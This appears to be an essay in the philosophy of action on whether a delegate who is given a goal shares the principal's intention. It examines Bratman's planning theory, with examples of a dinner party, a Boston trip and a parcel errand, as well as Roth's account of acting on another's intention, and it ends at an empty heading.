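# Whether an agent given a goal by a principal shares the principal's intention

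## What could be shared when one party gives another a goal

People often act through someone else. A patient asks a neighbour to collect a prescription, or an officer orders a soldier to hold a bridge. One party, the principal, gives a goal, and another, the delegate, takes it up and acts. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, have long worked on the related topic of shared intention, which is whatever makes "we intend to do this" true of two people walking together and false of two strangers on the same pavement. Their stock examples are partners on an equal footing, such as duettists or friends painting a house. Delegation is harder to classify, because the principal and the delegate may have a single intention between them, they may have separate intentions that happen to match, or the delegate may simply be doing something useful to the principal, and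 these cases can look exactly alike from outside.

### What the principal has to give

Suppose Joan is giving a dinner for six on Saturday and asks her friend Peter to buy the food. Joan's end is for six people to eat together at her flat. She also has a plan, meaning an intention with some of its means filled in. She will serve mushroom risotto at eight, with no nuts because of one guest, but she hasn't chosen a pudding and has no view about which shop Peter should use. Joan and Peter will also each have a sub-plan, a way of carrying out their own part. Joan's is to borrow chairs and start cooking at half past six, and Peter's might be to cycle to the market that morning. Joan need not know Peter's sub-plan, and it need not be the one she would have picked, but the two sub-plans must mesh, meaning that it must be possible to carry out both. They would not mesh if Peter planned to shop at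 seven, because Joan needs the food by half past six.

Joan wants the dinner because she has quarrelled with her brother and hopes an evening in company will mend things. These reasons are separate from her plan, since she could make peace with him on Friday and still go ahead with the dinner for fun.

Peter's whole goal is to buy the food, but for Joan that is only a means to having a dinner, which is itself a means to getting her and her brother speaking again. Asking whether Peter has "Joan's end" is therefore ambiguous, because the phrase could refer to any of these three ends.

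Peter could also get only some of what Joan has. If she hands him a list and says nothing about Saturday, he has part of her plan but doesn't know its purpose. If the market runs out of fresh mushrooms, he can't tell whether dried ones would do. If she tells him about the dinner and leaves the menu to him, he knows the purpose but has hardly any of the plan. He might know all about the brother, think the scheme unwise, and shop anyway because he wants a good meal. Or Joan might ask for nothing and only remark that six people are coming and the fridge is empty. Then Peter has a reason to go shopping but hasn't yet decided whether to go.

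Knowing about an end is also different from having it. Peter may know that Joan intends there to be a dinner and not care whether it happens, in which case he only has a belief about Joan.

### Intention on the planning theory

Most of this debate relies on the planning theory of intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argued that people settle in advance on what they will do, and that the resulting plans guide later conduct and coordinate activity over time in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. Intentions are typically parts of such plans. If Joan finds Friday and Saturday evening equally attractive and simply picks Saturday, she gains an intention, even though her desires and her beliefs about the merits of the two evenings need not have changed. For Bratman, an intention is therefore a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs.

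An intention shapes the thinking that follows it. Bratman's later lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* uses the example of his plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. Given the plan, he has to work out how to get there, and if he never gets a ticket, he can be criticized because his end and his means do not cohere. The plan also rules out a ticket to Paris for the same dates, and without new information there is rational pressure against reconsidering it. But he can decide later how to get from the airport to his sister's house. People have limited knowledge and a limited ability to work out details in advance, so their plans are normally partial, and they fill them in over time. Delegation makes use of this partiality, since Peter can fill in details that Joan's plan leaves open.

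A desire does much less than an intention. Bratman gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending both would be, because intentions are supposed to fit together into a plan that one could carry out in the world as one believes it to be. Abraham Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, distinguishes desire from intention by whether the person has finished deliberating. Someone who desires to do a thing, or sees a reason for it, may still be weighing it against other things, whereas someone who intends it has stopped. That is why it sounds odd to say that one intends to go for a walk and is deliberating about whether to go. People do change their minds, but on Roth's view, a person who continually reopened every decision would not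 have decided anything.

The planning theory also does not treat an intention as just another reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry gives Bratman's two grounds for this. If Joan's decision to have a dinner were only another reason to have it, it would be too weak to explain the strict demand that she either see to the food or give up the dinner. It would also be too strong, because a foolish decision could supply the deciding reason for acting on it. Giving Peter a reason to shop would therefore affect his thinking differently from giving him an intention to shop, and philosophers disagree about which of these a directive (an order, request or instruction) normally does.

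Believing that something will happen also differs from intending it. Joan may be certain that her brother will arrive late without intending that he should. Philosophers dispute whether intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Paul Grice observed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, which favours a connection. Bratman allows that people can intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed, and requires only that their intentions be consistent with their beliefs.

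Bratman argues from that demand for consistency that one can do a thing intentionally without having intended to do it. He imagines an ambidextrous player at two video games, one for each hand, each with a target to hit. The player knows that the games are linked so that both shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Each game is hard, and there is a reward for hitting either target, so it is sensible to try for both. Suppose the player hits the first target by skill. The player seems to have hit it intentionally. But if the player intended to hit it, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the other one, while knowing that both intentions could not succeed. That would be irrational, and the player has done nothing irrational. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's view multiplies states resembling intention, and one could instead let the player have both intentions and treat consistency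 as a demand that it is sometimes sensible to override.

If Bratman is right, a delegate can knowingly and skilfully bring about what the principal wanted without intending it. A case that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe supports the same conclusion without relying on the video games. A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and carries on pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, though he intends only to pump the water and neither intends nor desires the harm.

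Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, rejects the planning theory and defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. On that view, Peter would share Joan's intention if he had a matching desire and a matching belief about how to satisfy it, and there would be no further state to pass on. Other critics accept intentions as distinct states but doubt Bratman's norms, and hold that the supposed demands of consistency and coherence come down to whatever reasons there are for acting one way or another. Michael Thompson, following Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state and takes it to be a way of already being under way with an action. The question would then be whether Joan and Peter are both under way with the same thing. Roth disagrees with Bratman about how people share intentions, but agrees that to intend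 is to be settled. This feature makes delegation puzzling because somebody has settled a question, but it is unclear for whom.

### Senses of "share"

Two parties can share an intention in the sense that each has their own intention with the same content, much as two people share a birthday. They can also share one in the sense that a single intention belongs to both, as siblings share a parent. People who talk about shared intentions shift between these senses, and there are other possibilities in between.

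In the thinnest sense, two people share an intention when they intend the same thing. Joan and a stranger across town may both intend to serve mushroom risotto to six people on Saturday, though nothing connects them. People in full view of each other can also match in this way. In an example of John Searle's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry, rain begins to fall on a park and each picnicker runs to the central shelter. In a second case, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Each picnicker and each dancer intends to reach the shelter, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle explains the difference by saying that each dancer has a "we-intention", a basic attitude different in kind from ordinary intention, which a person could have even if the others were a hallucination.

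People can coordinate without sharing an intention. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill 2025) describes two antisocial people washing their dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They anticipate each other's movements and politely work around them, but they are not washing up together. Having the same large aim and intending to contribute to it is not enough either. Searle imagines business school graduates who all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each pursues their own interests, intending to do their part to help humanity that way. Intuitively, they are not acting collectively.

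A second possibility is that the two intentions have a common origin. Joan thinks the matter over and decides that Peter will do the shopping, and Peter takes up her decision without deliberating again. Daniel Story (2020), building on Roth in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, notes that one can take this sharing more or less literally. Joan and Peter may have a single intention between them, or each may have a separate intention with the same content and the same source in Joan's deliberation. Story adopts the second view because it is less strange, though he suspects that the difference is largely one of terminology. On either view, Peter differs from the woman across town because his intention came from Joan's. He and Joan need not share a plan in every detail, since he may still have to work out for himself how to get the rice.

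Two people's intentions can also be linked by their content. Joan might intend that she and Peter put on the dinner partly through Peter's intention that they do so, and Peter might intend that they do it partly through hers. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking. Joan and Peter still have separate intentions, and each intention could have begun in that person's own deliberation.

In the most literal sense, a shared intention is one intention with more than one subject. Butterfill explains this through an ambiguity in plural sentences. "The fans left the stadium" is true because each fan left, but "The fans completely blocked the road" can be true even if no single fan blocked much of it. Similarly, "the twins intended to win" describes two intentions if the twins are competing in a sprint that only one can win. If they are tied together for a three-legged race, the sentence can be read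 as describing a single intention that belongs to both.

Butterfill uses this last idea, the plural subject, as one of three strategies for explaining shared intention. Another appeals to an aggregate subject, which has intentions of its own and whose parts are also subjects. He compares it to the Portuguese man o' war, an animal made up of polyps that were each born as animals. An aggregate can outlast its members, as a barrier of protestors does when one leaves and another steps in. It can also have preferences that none of its members has, as when a group acts on a ranking that puts pubs first although every member prefers wine bars. The third strategy is reductive and builds shared intention out of the ordinary attitudes of individuals, as Bratman does with interlocking intentions. Story offers transmission from principal to delegate as an alternative to reduction, but his two-intention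 version seems to fit Butterfill's definition of reduction, since each state in it belongs to an individual.

Aggregates matter for delegation because many principals are organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student doing rocket research that the United States funds to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and has no interest in the race. If the country counts as a subject with a goal, the student is part of that subject and advances its goal without being committed to it.

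Butterfill thinks that all three strategies are needed, although they are usually treated as rivals, because people could deliberately live by any of them. Two flatmates who had just read one of the theories, for example, might do the washing-up as it prescribes, and in time do so without thinking. He admits that this reasoning might justify including any theory at all. He also says that there is not yet a way to find out whether people who act together think of themselves as a plural subject. His argument allows for several kinds of sharing but does not settle which, if any, Joan and Peter have.

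### Three questions for any delegation

To share a principal's intention, a delegate might have to hold some or all of the principal's end, the plan so far, a sub-plan that meshes with the principal's, and the principal's reasons. The end can be specified at different levels, such as getting the food, holding the dinner, or bringing about the reconciliation. The reasons are perhaps the easiest to do without. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable, and on Bratman's account, partners can likewise act for different reasons.

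Another question is how much the delegate must be able to understand. A child sent to the shop with a sealed note for the grocer brings back the rice as reliably as Peter would, but may have no idea what a dinner party is. Perhaps a delegate must understand the end, or that the principal has an intention at all, or only the next step. Story, following Roth, holds that a delegate who could not understand the principal's reasons, or would not endorse them, does not act for those reasons. Bratman requires more complicated thoughts about the other party's intention, but allows them to be tacit, present in how someone is disposed to respond and never put into words.

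The last question is whether the principal must depend on the delegate in return. In Bratman's account, each party's intention persists, other things being equal, only if the other's does. In Story's, the delegate's intention derives from the principal's, but the principal's need not depend on the delegate's. The dependence between Joan and Peter could be mutual or one-way. If Joan would call off the dinner without Peter, they depend on each other. If she would order pizza instead, her intention would survive his dropping out, but he would have no reason to shop for Saturday if she cancelled.

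## Two people travelling to Boston together: Bratman's account

Bratman developed his account of shared intention for people on an equal footing. His example in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* is two people, call them Ruth and Tom, who intend to travel to Boston together. Bratman asks what each of them would have to intend and believe, and how their attitudes would have to connect, for them to share this intention. He wants an answer that uses only what the planning theory already needs to explain how one person grows vegetables or takes a long trip. If he succeeds, we can explain their shared intention without supposing a group mind or a special mental state such as Searle's we-intention.

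Bratman starts from the effects of a shared intention. If Ruth and Tom share the intention to go to Boston, they will tend to coordinate their actions and planning, and when they disagree they will bargain within limits. They may argue about whether to drive, but both will take for granted that they are going. Bratman then looks for a set of individual intentions that would have these effects as long as each person was rational about their own plans.

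### The five building blocks

First, Ruth and Tom each intend that the two of them travel to Boston together. This is more than each intending to go and expecting the other to go too. Bratman uses "travel together" in a thin sense that covers even two people who happen to take the same plane, because otherwise his account of acting together would be circular. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, shows why it isn't enough for each person to intend only their own part. If he intends to make a side dish for dinner and his wife intends to bake a cake, neither is under any rational pressure to see to the main course. If Tom intended only his own journey, Ruth's trouble with her luggage would be no concern of his. But because he intends the joint trip, he is rationally required to take the means to it, which include getting Ruth onto the plane. Bratman therefore expects each of them to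 be at least slightly disposed to help the other.

Second, their intentions interlock, so each intends the trip partly by way of the other's intention. Ruth could intend that they both get to Boston and plan to do this by throwing Tom into the trunk of her car. She could tell him "we're going to Boston", in what Bratman calls the mafia sense. The first block holds here, but the second fails because Tom's intention has no role in her plan.

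Third, each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh and mutual responsiveness. Ruth might not put Tom in the trunk but still trick him. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines someone who intends that he and another person go to New York and relies on the other's intention to go, but means to trick the other into taking the train when the other plans to drive. Their intentions interlock, but one person is overriding the other's plan. Their responsiveness must also serve the joint trip. Two soldiers fighting each other to the death respond closely to each other, but not in pursuit of anything they are doing together.

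Fourth, other things being equal, each person will keep their intention if and only if the other does. Bratman says this could be because going alone would be no fun, because neither can board the plane without the other's help, or because they have promised each other to go. He doesn't think promises are essential, since two Ayn Rand fans who have each announced that they owe the other nothing could still sing a duet. He also doesn't require that each intention caused the other, only that each helps sustain the other.

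The fifth block is that all of this is out in the open, so that each of them can know it from evidence. Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* describes a case without this openness. Four neighbours around a courtyard are each preparing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise it at six o'clock with the windows open, but not that the others know this too. Each decides to sing along so that all four will sing it together. The four sing the anthem together, as each intended, but they don't do it together intentionally.

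The first block raises a problem about control. Tom decides whether he goes, so it is unclear how Ruth can intend that *they* go. Bratman answers with the fourth block. Tom's intention will persist if Ruth's does, so she can be fairly confident that the trip will happen if she keeps intending it. Tom can reason the same way about her. Each therefore has enough control over the outcome to intend it, although Roth doubts that intentions which depend on each other in this way settle anything.

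### Sub-plans that clash and sub-plans that mesh

The usual illustration of mesh is two people painting a house. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, both intend that they paint it, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, so their sub-plans clash. If one planned to paint the walls and the other the window frames, their sub-plans would differ but would mesh.

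*Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Bratman's 1993 conditions, which require each party to intend that they act "in accordance with and because of" the parties' intentions and meshing sub-plans. Each party therefore intends the mesh, which needn't exist yet. In his lecture slides on the house example, Bratman (2014) says that the painters may still have to bargain or deliberate to reach a mesh, and that their intention to reach one gives them a reason to do so. If two painters' colours matched by luck, and they would have done nothing about a mismatch, they would lack the cooperative attitude Bratman wants to capture.

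A clash can also go unnoticed by one party. In another of Shapiro's kitchen examples, one cook plans to deglaze a pan with water, but the other thinks wine would be better and secretly swaps the contents of the measuring cup. Both cooks acted intentionally in making the dinner, but the second deliberately thwarted the first's sub-plan without the first knowing.

Ludwig thinks that Bratman asks for too much mesh. He imagines that Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until they reach the other's starting point. Their sub-plans didn't mesh completely, but it seems clear that they intentionally painted the house together. Ludwig concludes that the intention must include a margin for error.

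It is hard to say how wide this margin should be. Ludwig also describes two mafia men from rival families, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to the same deserted lot and put him in a car trunk. Their sub-plans fit together perfectly until they reach the lot, but they share no intention to go to New York. Ludwig suggests that the parties must intend to be roughly "on the same page" about their roles when the time comes to act, but he leaves open how to make this more exact. Delegation needs this margin more than house painting does, because a delegate often has to guess details the principal never mentioned.

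### Different reasons and unspoken contents

On Bratman's account, two people may paint a house together for different reasons, one because they can't stand the colour and the other because they can't stand the mildew. Their reasons can differ because the pressure to coordinate comes from what each person intends. Once someone intends that the two of them paint the house by way of meshing sub-plans, they have to take account of the other's plans, whatever their reason for painting it.

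Some philosophers require more than Bratman does. Christine Korsgaard holds that people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves, and Raimo Tuomela, in his later work, requires reasons that belong to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects so strong a demand, but suggests that an activity may no longer count as shared if someone joins it to gain control over the other person.

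Bratman allows the complicated contents of the intentions in the second and third blocks to be tacit, so Tom can have these intentions even if, like most travellers, he has never thought "I intend that we go by way of your intention and meshing sub-plans". He may consciously intend only that he and Ruth travel together, yet keep track of her arrangements and adjust his own to suit them. If he finds that he has booked a flight she can't catch, he thinks "oh darn it". Bratman thinks a web of such dispositions is enough to give Tom the more complicated intention. He also allows that other psychological mechanisms might give other people the same intention.

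### Why the conditions are only sufficient

According to Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, Bratman offered his conditions for shared intention in 1992 as both necessary and sufficient, but by 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient, because shared intention might take more than one form. He calls this a "strategy of sufficiency".

Bratman needs only sufficient conditions, because he wants to show that acting together does not require anything fundamentally different from individual planning. If ordinary intentions, suitably connected, are enough for a shared intention in even one important kind of case, then shared intention as such does not need a new ingredient. Bratman admits that he has not proved that human beings share intentions in this way, but he considers it a reasonable inference to the best explanation, given that people are planners anyway.

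Ludwig agrees with nearly all of this but thinks the list is too long. He imagines a group that has the intentions in the first three blocks when the stakes are high and the odds are poor. The members might doubt that they will succeed, and their intentions might persist without depending on one another. If they did succeed in the way they intended, it would be hard to deny that they had acted together intentionally, so the fourth and fifth blocks would be unnecessary. The conditions are still sufficient with those blocks added, but Ludwig points out that they would also be sufficient if we added that everyone in the group wears an orange hat. He wants the shortest list that is still sufficient, because only that would tell us what a shared intention consists in. His complaint is fair if one wants to know what sharing is, but it is less of a problem for Bratman's argument about continuity,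 as Ludwig more or less concedes.

Shapiro objects that hired painters can paint a house together while caring only about their wages. This objection, too, counts against Bratman's conditions only if he means them to be necessary.

### The Stranger on Fifth Avenue

A simpler theory would say that people act together when each is doing what best serves their own values, given what the other is doing, and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The first condition is an informal version of what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

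Bratman argues in his 2008 paper that this is too weak, using an example adapted from Margaret Gilbert. Two people are walking down Fifth Avenue together, and a third man, the Stranger, is walking alongside them at about the same speed. Each of the three adjusts to the other two so that nobody collides, each is doing what seems best given what the others are doing, and all of them know this. The equilibrium theory therefore applies to all three, so it can't explain why only the two companions are walking together.

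Bratman argues that the theory fails because expecting something is different from intending it. He imagines that the Stranger would like to stop one of the companions from getting down the street but knows he is not strong enough. The Stranger expects the companion to keep walking and plans around this, but he doesn't treat the companion's progress as an end to promote. He would not help if the companion stumbled, and he would get in the way if he had the chance. He expects that the companion will walk because the companion intends to, though he would rather push them along himself. The case has something close to the mutual dependence of the fourth block, and everything is in the open, but the other blocks need not hold.

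Sinhababu, who takes an intention to be a desire paired with a belief, could say that the Stranger lacks a desire that the companion get down the street. But for Bratman, adding that desire would not be enough. The Stranger might wish the companion well and still make no plans to help, since desires, unlike intentions, don't require anyone to look for means. The example bears on delegation because a delegate, like the Stranger, could accurately predict what the principal will do and fit their own conduct around it without sharing the principal's intention.

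### From the trip to a parcel

The Boston trip can become a delegation in two steps. Suppose Ruth and Tom were going to Boston to collect a parcel from a depot, but Ruth hurts her back the day before. They agree that Tom will go alone while she deals with the depot by telephone. They no longer intend to travel together, but they may still intend that they get the parcel home, and all five blocks can hold of that intention. Distance doesn't prevent this, since people often carry out parts of a joint task in different places.

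Now suppose Ruth and Tom had never planned a trip. Ruth, the principal, wants the parcel but can't travel, so she asks Tom, the delegate, to fetch it. He says yes, and she has nothing left to do.

Whether the first block applies here depends on what Tom intends. Ruth intends that Tom fetch the parcel, and Tom intends to fetch it. He may or may not also intend that the two of them get it home. The difference would show if he reached the depot and learned that the parcel was at another branch five miles away. If he intended only to go to the depot and ask, he has done what he intended and can go home. If he intends that the parcel reach Ruth, he must find another way to get it to her, and will drive the five miles or telephone her. Even then, it is a little strained to call this something *they* are doing, when all Ruth did was ask.

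Ruth satisfies her half of the second block, because asking Tom is a way of getting something done through his intention. She would not satisfy it if Tom were going to Boston anyway and she had the depot hide the parcel in his car. Tom's half is less certain. He knows that he is going because Ruth intends him to, but, as with the Stranger, knowing this is not the same as intending it. He would come closer if he intended the errand to depend on what she intends. For instance, if the depot demanded a forty-dollar storage fee, he might ask whether she still wanted the parcel before paying.

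Mesh is easy to achieve, because Ruth has few sub-plans for Tom's to conflict with. It can still fail if, for example, she means to send the parcel on by a post that leaves at six and he plans to get back at nine. Mutual responsiveness depends on whether they stay in touch. If Ruth turns off her telephone, Tom can adjust to her instructions, but she can't adjust to anything he does. This resembles what Bratman calls "prepackaged cooperation", where people plan together and then each follows the plan, so that they share the planning but not the carrying out. Ludwig would be more lenient, because he concludes that collective action does not require mutual responsiveness. He reasons that saboteurs who have orders never to contact one another can still carry out a mission together.

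As with Joan's dinner, the fourth block usually holds in one direction, because Tom has no reason to go if Ruth cancels. It is less clear whether her intention also depends on his, since Bratman's three grounds give different answers. Ruth isn't travelling, so the pleasure of company no longer ties her intention to Tom's. Her intention will lapse with his if nobody else can fetch the parcel, but not if a courier would do it for twenty dollars. A promise may bind Tom to go without binding Ruth to anything. The answer also depends on how we describe her intention. If Tom drops out, her intention that *Tom* fetch the parcel ends, but her intention that somebody fetch it may continue. It does not matter that Ruth's intention came first and gave rise to Tom's, because Bratman is concerned only with what keeps the two intentions going.

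The fifth block is normally still present, since a request brings the principal's intention into the open. If the parcel were Tom's own birthday present and Ruth had told him it was printer paper, he would be wrong about her reasons. But Bratman doesn't require people to share reasons, and Tom would still know that she intended him to fetch the parcel.

A friend's favour can therefore come close to meeting all five conditions, if the friend cares whether the parcel arrives and nobody else could go. An errand that Ruth would just as happily give to a courier fails the fourth condition. On Ludwig's shorter list, that failure wouldn't count against their sharing an intention, and the main question would be whether Tom intends the parcel to get home by way of both his intention and Ruth's.

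### Where one party has authority

Bratman limits his account to what he calls "modest sociality", which is small-scale shared activity where no participant has authority over another. This includes a duet or two friends walking together, but excludes an orchestra with a conductor, a school trip led by a teacher, and a language teacher guiding a beginner through an exchange. He sets these last cases aside without denying that something is shared in them. Tom's favour to Ruth may well fall within modest sociality, since they are friends and he is free to say no. If Ruth were his employer and told him to go, the errand would fall outside it.

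Shapiro argues that the account can be extended to cover authority. He imagines a group of friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier voyage they failed to coordinate in storms and wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so this time they appoint one of themselves as captain. It would be odd if appointing a captain meant they were no longer sailing together.

Shapiro notes that the captain, like the crew, needs everyone's sub-plans to mesh, because it would be disastrous if she planned to dock in Maine and they planned to dock in Nova Scotia. She has another way of making them mesh, which is to give an order. She intends the crew to adopt the order as a sub-plan and revise their other sub-plans to fit, and the crew intend to do so. Shapiro does relax the demand for mutual responsiveness in action, since the crew may take their cues from the captain and not from each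 other. His example shows that authority needn't destroy a shared intention that people already have, but not that a directive can create one, because the friends all wanted to reach Nova Scotia before anyone was captain, whereas Tom may have had no interest in the parcel until Ruth asked.

While explaining how each traveller can intend the joint trip, Bratman briefly grants that in "special asymmetric cases" one person may be in a position to control how another acts, and can then intend that the other act in that way. He does not say whether a request or an order gives that much control. If it does, Ruth can intend that Tom fetch the parcel without any mutual dependence between them. But this concession concerns only what the principal can intend, and Tom might fetch the parcel without having the same end as Ruth.

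Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for shared intention, and he expressly allows that other arrangements of attitudes might also amount to it. A principal and a delegate who fail one of the conditions may therefore still share an intention. We could rule this out for Ruth and Tom only with a condition that every shared intention has to meet, and Bratman doesn't claim to have found one. Since Ruth's intention would survive Tom's dropping out, showing that they do share an intention would take an account that doesn't require each person's intention to depend on the other's.

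## A driver told to turn left: Roth on acting directly on another's intention

Bratman's account left open whether a principal and a delegate can share an intention when only the delegate's intention depends on the other's. Roth's *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (2014) contains an example of one way they could. Someone is driving to a conference in an unfamiliar city. His guide, a bad driver who has studied the route, tells him to turn left, and he does. She chose the turn because it leads to a street called Dunedin and from there to High Street, which goes downtown. The driver doesn't know this and is attending only to the turn, but Roth thinks he is turning left in order to get to High Street. If that is right, the driver acts on the guide's intention, and for her reasons, without having thought about the route.

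### Acting without deciding again

Roth starts with how people act on their own earlier decisions. Suppose the driver decided on Monday to go for a bike ride on Thursday. When he gets on his bike on Thursday, he could have come to intend the ride in two ways. He may have weighed it against a film and decided on it again, which Roth calls re-issuing the intention. Or he may be carrying out Monday's decision, which his memory has preserved, without reconsidering it. If he always had to re-issue his intentions, deciding in advance would give him no control over what he did later.

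Philosophers of action mostly assume that a person can act directly only on his own intentions. Roth calls this assumption Individualism. On this view, A can act on B's intention only by re-issuing it as his own. If B intends A to do some shopping, A has to decide for himself whether to shop, even if his motive is to do what B wants. His reasons for going may be unacceptable to B. If he decides to go but stays at home, he lets down only himself, because he committed himself on his own authority alone.

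Roth denies this. His thesis of Practical Intimacy holds that one person can take up an intention that another person formed and act on it without re-issuing it. Suppose two friends are going out for dinner, and one gets to choose the restaurant because it is her birthday. She chooses an Indian one, and they go there. If her friend had first considered whether to go there, she would only have made a suggestion. He is acting on his own intention to let her choose, but Roth thinks he must also be acting on her intention to go to the Indian restaurant, or she would not have settled where they would eat.

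An individualist could reply that the friend settled the matter himself when he agreed to go wherever she chose, and that he only learned from her where that was. This seems to describe the birthday dinner fairly, but it fits other cases less well. Roth mentions a stranger at an accident who tells a bystander to call an ambulance. The bystander never agreed to do what the stranger said, and if he grants the stranger authority only after hearing the instruction, he is in effect deciding whether to follow it. Earlier agreements can also be too narrow. Suppose one friend lets another, who knows about modern art, plan their day at a museum, and they find it overcrowded. It seems reasonable for her to change the plan, though he only agreed to let her plan a museum visit.

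Roth therefore suggests that the authority might not come from assent. We don't assent to the authority of our own past decisions, and perhaps we also have some authority over one another because we are social creatures. He does not claim to have shown this. In a later survey, *Interpersonal Obligation in Joint Action* (Roth 2018), he admits that the account is incomplete without an explanation of which of other people's intentions can enter a person's reasoning in this way.

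### Passing on an attitude

Roth adds two conditions to Practical Intimacy, which could otherwise sound like one mind controlling another person's body. First, the principal has to communicate the intention to the delegate, just as memory has to preserve one's own intention from Monday to Thursday. The delegate need not know whose intention it is, since he might take orders over a special telephone line from a superior he can't identify. Second, the delegate must intend the act himself. Otherwise someone who went to the shop because Lisa told him to would be going on purpose without intending to go, having only a belief about what Lisa intends.

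The driver therefore does intend to turn left. Unlike an intention he formed alone, this one came from the guide, and she has authority over it. He did not weigh the reasons for turning, and if someone asks him why he is doing it, he will soon have to refer them to her. She can also correct him if he does something other than what she meant.

Roth holds that the guide passes on her attitude of intending as well as its content. If she passed on only the content, the driver's turning left, she would be giving him a possibility to consider, and a command would be no different from a suggestion. Roth compares this to asking someone the time. A person who hears "ten past four" normally just believes it, without assessing the evidence, so the speaker seems to have passed on a belief. Following Tyler Burge, Roth says that memory can do something similar within one person, by preserving a conclusion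 together with the person's commitment to it and justification for it. Roth grants that communication doesn't always pass on attitudes, and thinks this is a good thing.

The comparison shows that people don't treat everything they hear as something to think over. It doesn't show that a command passes on an intention, because a command might differ from a suggestion only in giving a much stronger reason. Daniel Story, who extends the idea to directives in general, has to address this alternative.

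### The sofa and the fridge

An intention usually rests on reasons, and the driver doesn't know the guide's. Roth (2017), in *Entitlement to Reasons for Action*, argues that the driver can act for those reasons anyway. Roth again starts with one person, a man who decides to move his sofa to the edge of the living room so that a new fridge can get past. When he moves it, he is thinking only about the sofa, but he is still moving it to make way for the fridge. Roth's evidence is that the move succeeds only if the fridge fits through. If it doesn't, the man hasn't moved the sofa far enough and will have to try again. We could also judge the move by whether it was graceful or impressed his housemates, but those standards don't show what he was doing.

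Roth concludes that people can be related to a reason for acting in some way other than having it in mind and using it to guide what they do. He calls this other relation entitlement. Someone might object that people act only for reasons that guide them in this way, as when a person in a seminar raises a hand higher until the speaker notices. On that view, the man's only reason for moving the sofa is that he had decided to. Roth agrees that people sometimes act for such a reason, for example if a therapist has told them to practise following through on their decisions. But normally, if the man said that he was moving the sofa because he had decided to, we would ask why he had decided to. Roth doesn't offer a theory of entitlement, and says only that it probably depends on history, in that the man once considered the fridge when deliberating and this led to the decision he is now carrying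 out.

In the car, the guide did the deliberating. Roth thinks the guide's reason sets the standard for the driver's success too. Suppose she tells him to go left, but he mishears this as "go west" and turns right. He may be blameless, but he is failing at what he is doing, because High Street is in the other direction.

This example is less convincing than the sofa example. A driver who turns right also fails at two aims he had in mind himself: following the instruction and, probably, getting to the conference on time. To isolate the guide's reason, we would need a case in which he misses High Street but gets downtown just as quickly, and it would be odd to insist that he had failed in that case. The man with the sofa had also once thought about the fridge himself, whereas the driver never thought about High Street. Roth accepts that his claim is controversial. If he is right, the driver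 could fully explain his own action only with the guide's help.

### Where entitlement fails

According to Roth, the driver can be entitled to the guide's reasons without knowing them, but only if he could come to understand them well enough to endorse them, by communicating with her or by working through her reasoning himself. If the child with Joan's sealed note couldn't grasp what a dinner party is, the child would not be acting for Joan's reasons. A guard who works only for the pay and rejects the purpose of the job would not be acting for his employer's reasons either. Roth says that a person without this entitlement is just doing the other's bidding.

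In another example, the guide chose the High Street route partly because it passes a café where her ex sits outside with his laptop, and she wants to torment him by being seen with the driver. The driver would never knowingly act for such a purpose, and Roth thinks it is clearly not his reason for turning left. Roth suggests a further limit, that the driver is entitled only to considerations the guide regards as contributing to what they are doing together. This excludes tormenting the ex, which does not help them get downtown.

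Roth is less sure about innocent purposes that lie beyond the shared end, and he leaves the question open. Suppose the guide is going downtown to see a game, and the driver, who doesn't know this, is going to a museum. Getting her to the game doesn't help them get downtown, so by the suggested rule he is not turning left for that reason. But the game may affect which part of downtown they should head for, and then her purpose would help set the standard for what he is doing.

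Principals often have further purposes like this. If Ruth wants her parcel for a wedding on Saturday and Tom has never heard of the wedding, it is unclear whether he is fetching the parcel for that purpose. The errand also differs from the car journey, where the driver wanted to get downtown before the guide said anything, so they already had a shared end for her reasons to serve. Tom had no interest in the parcel until Ruth asked, so any end they share must have come from her request. Roth's rule assumes that a shared end already exists.

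Knowing that a reason is a bad one can also remove the entitlement. Suppose High Street is closed, and the driver knows this but the guide doesn't. If he hasn't realised she is heading there, he can still be turning left to reach it, just as someone who has forgotten that the beer is finished can open the fridge to get a beer. But if he remembers the closure, knows the area and could easily see her plan, it makes no sense to say that he is turning left to take High Street downtown. Roth is also inclined to deny the entitlement if the guide uses a trick to keep the driver from noticing a plan he would have rejected.

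### Merely doing as one is told

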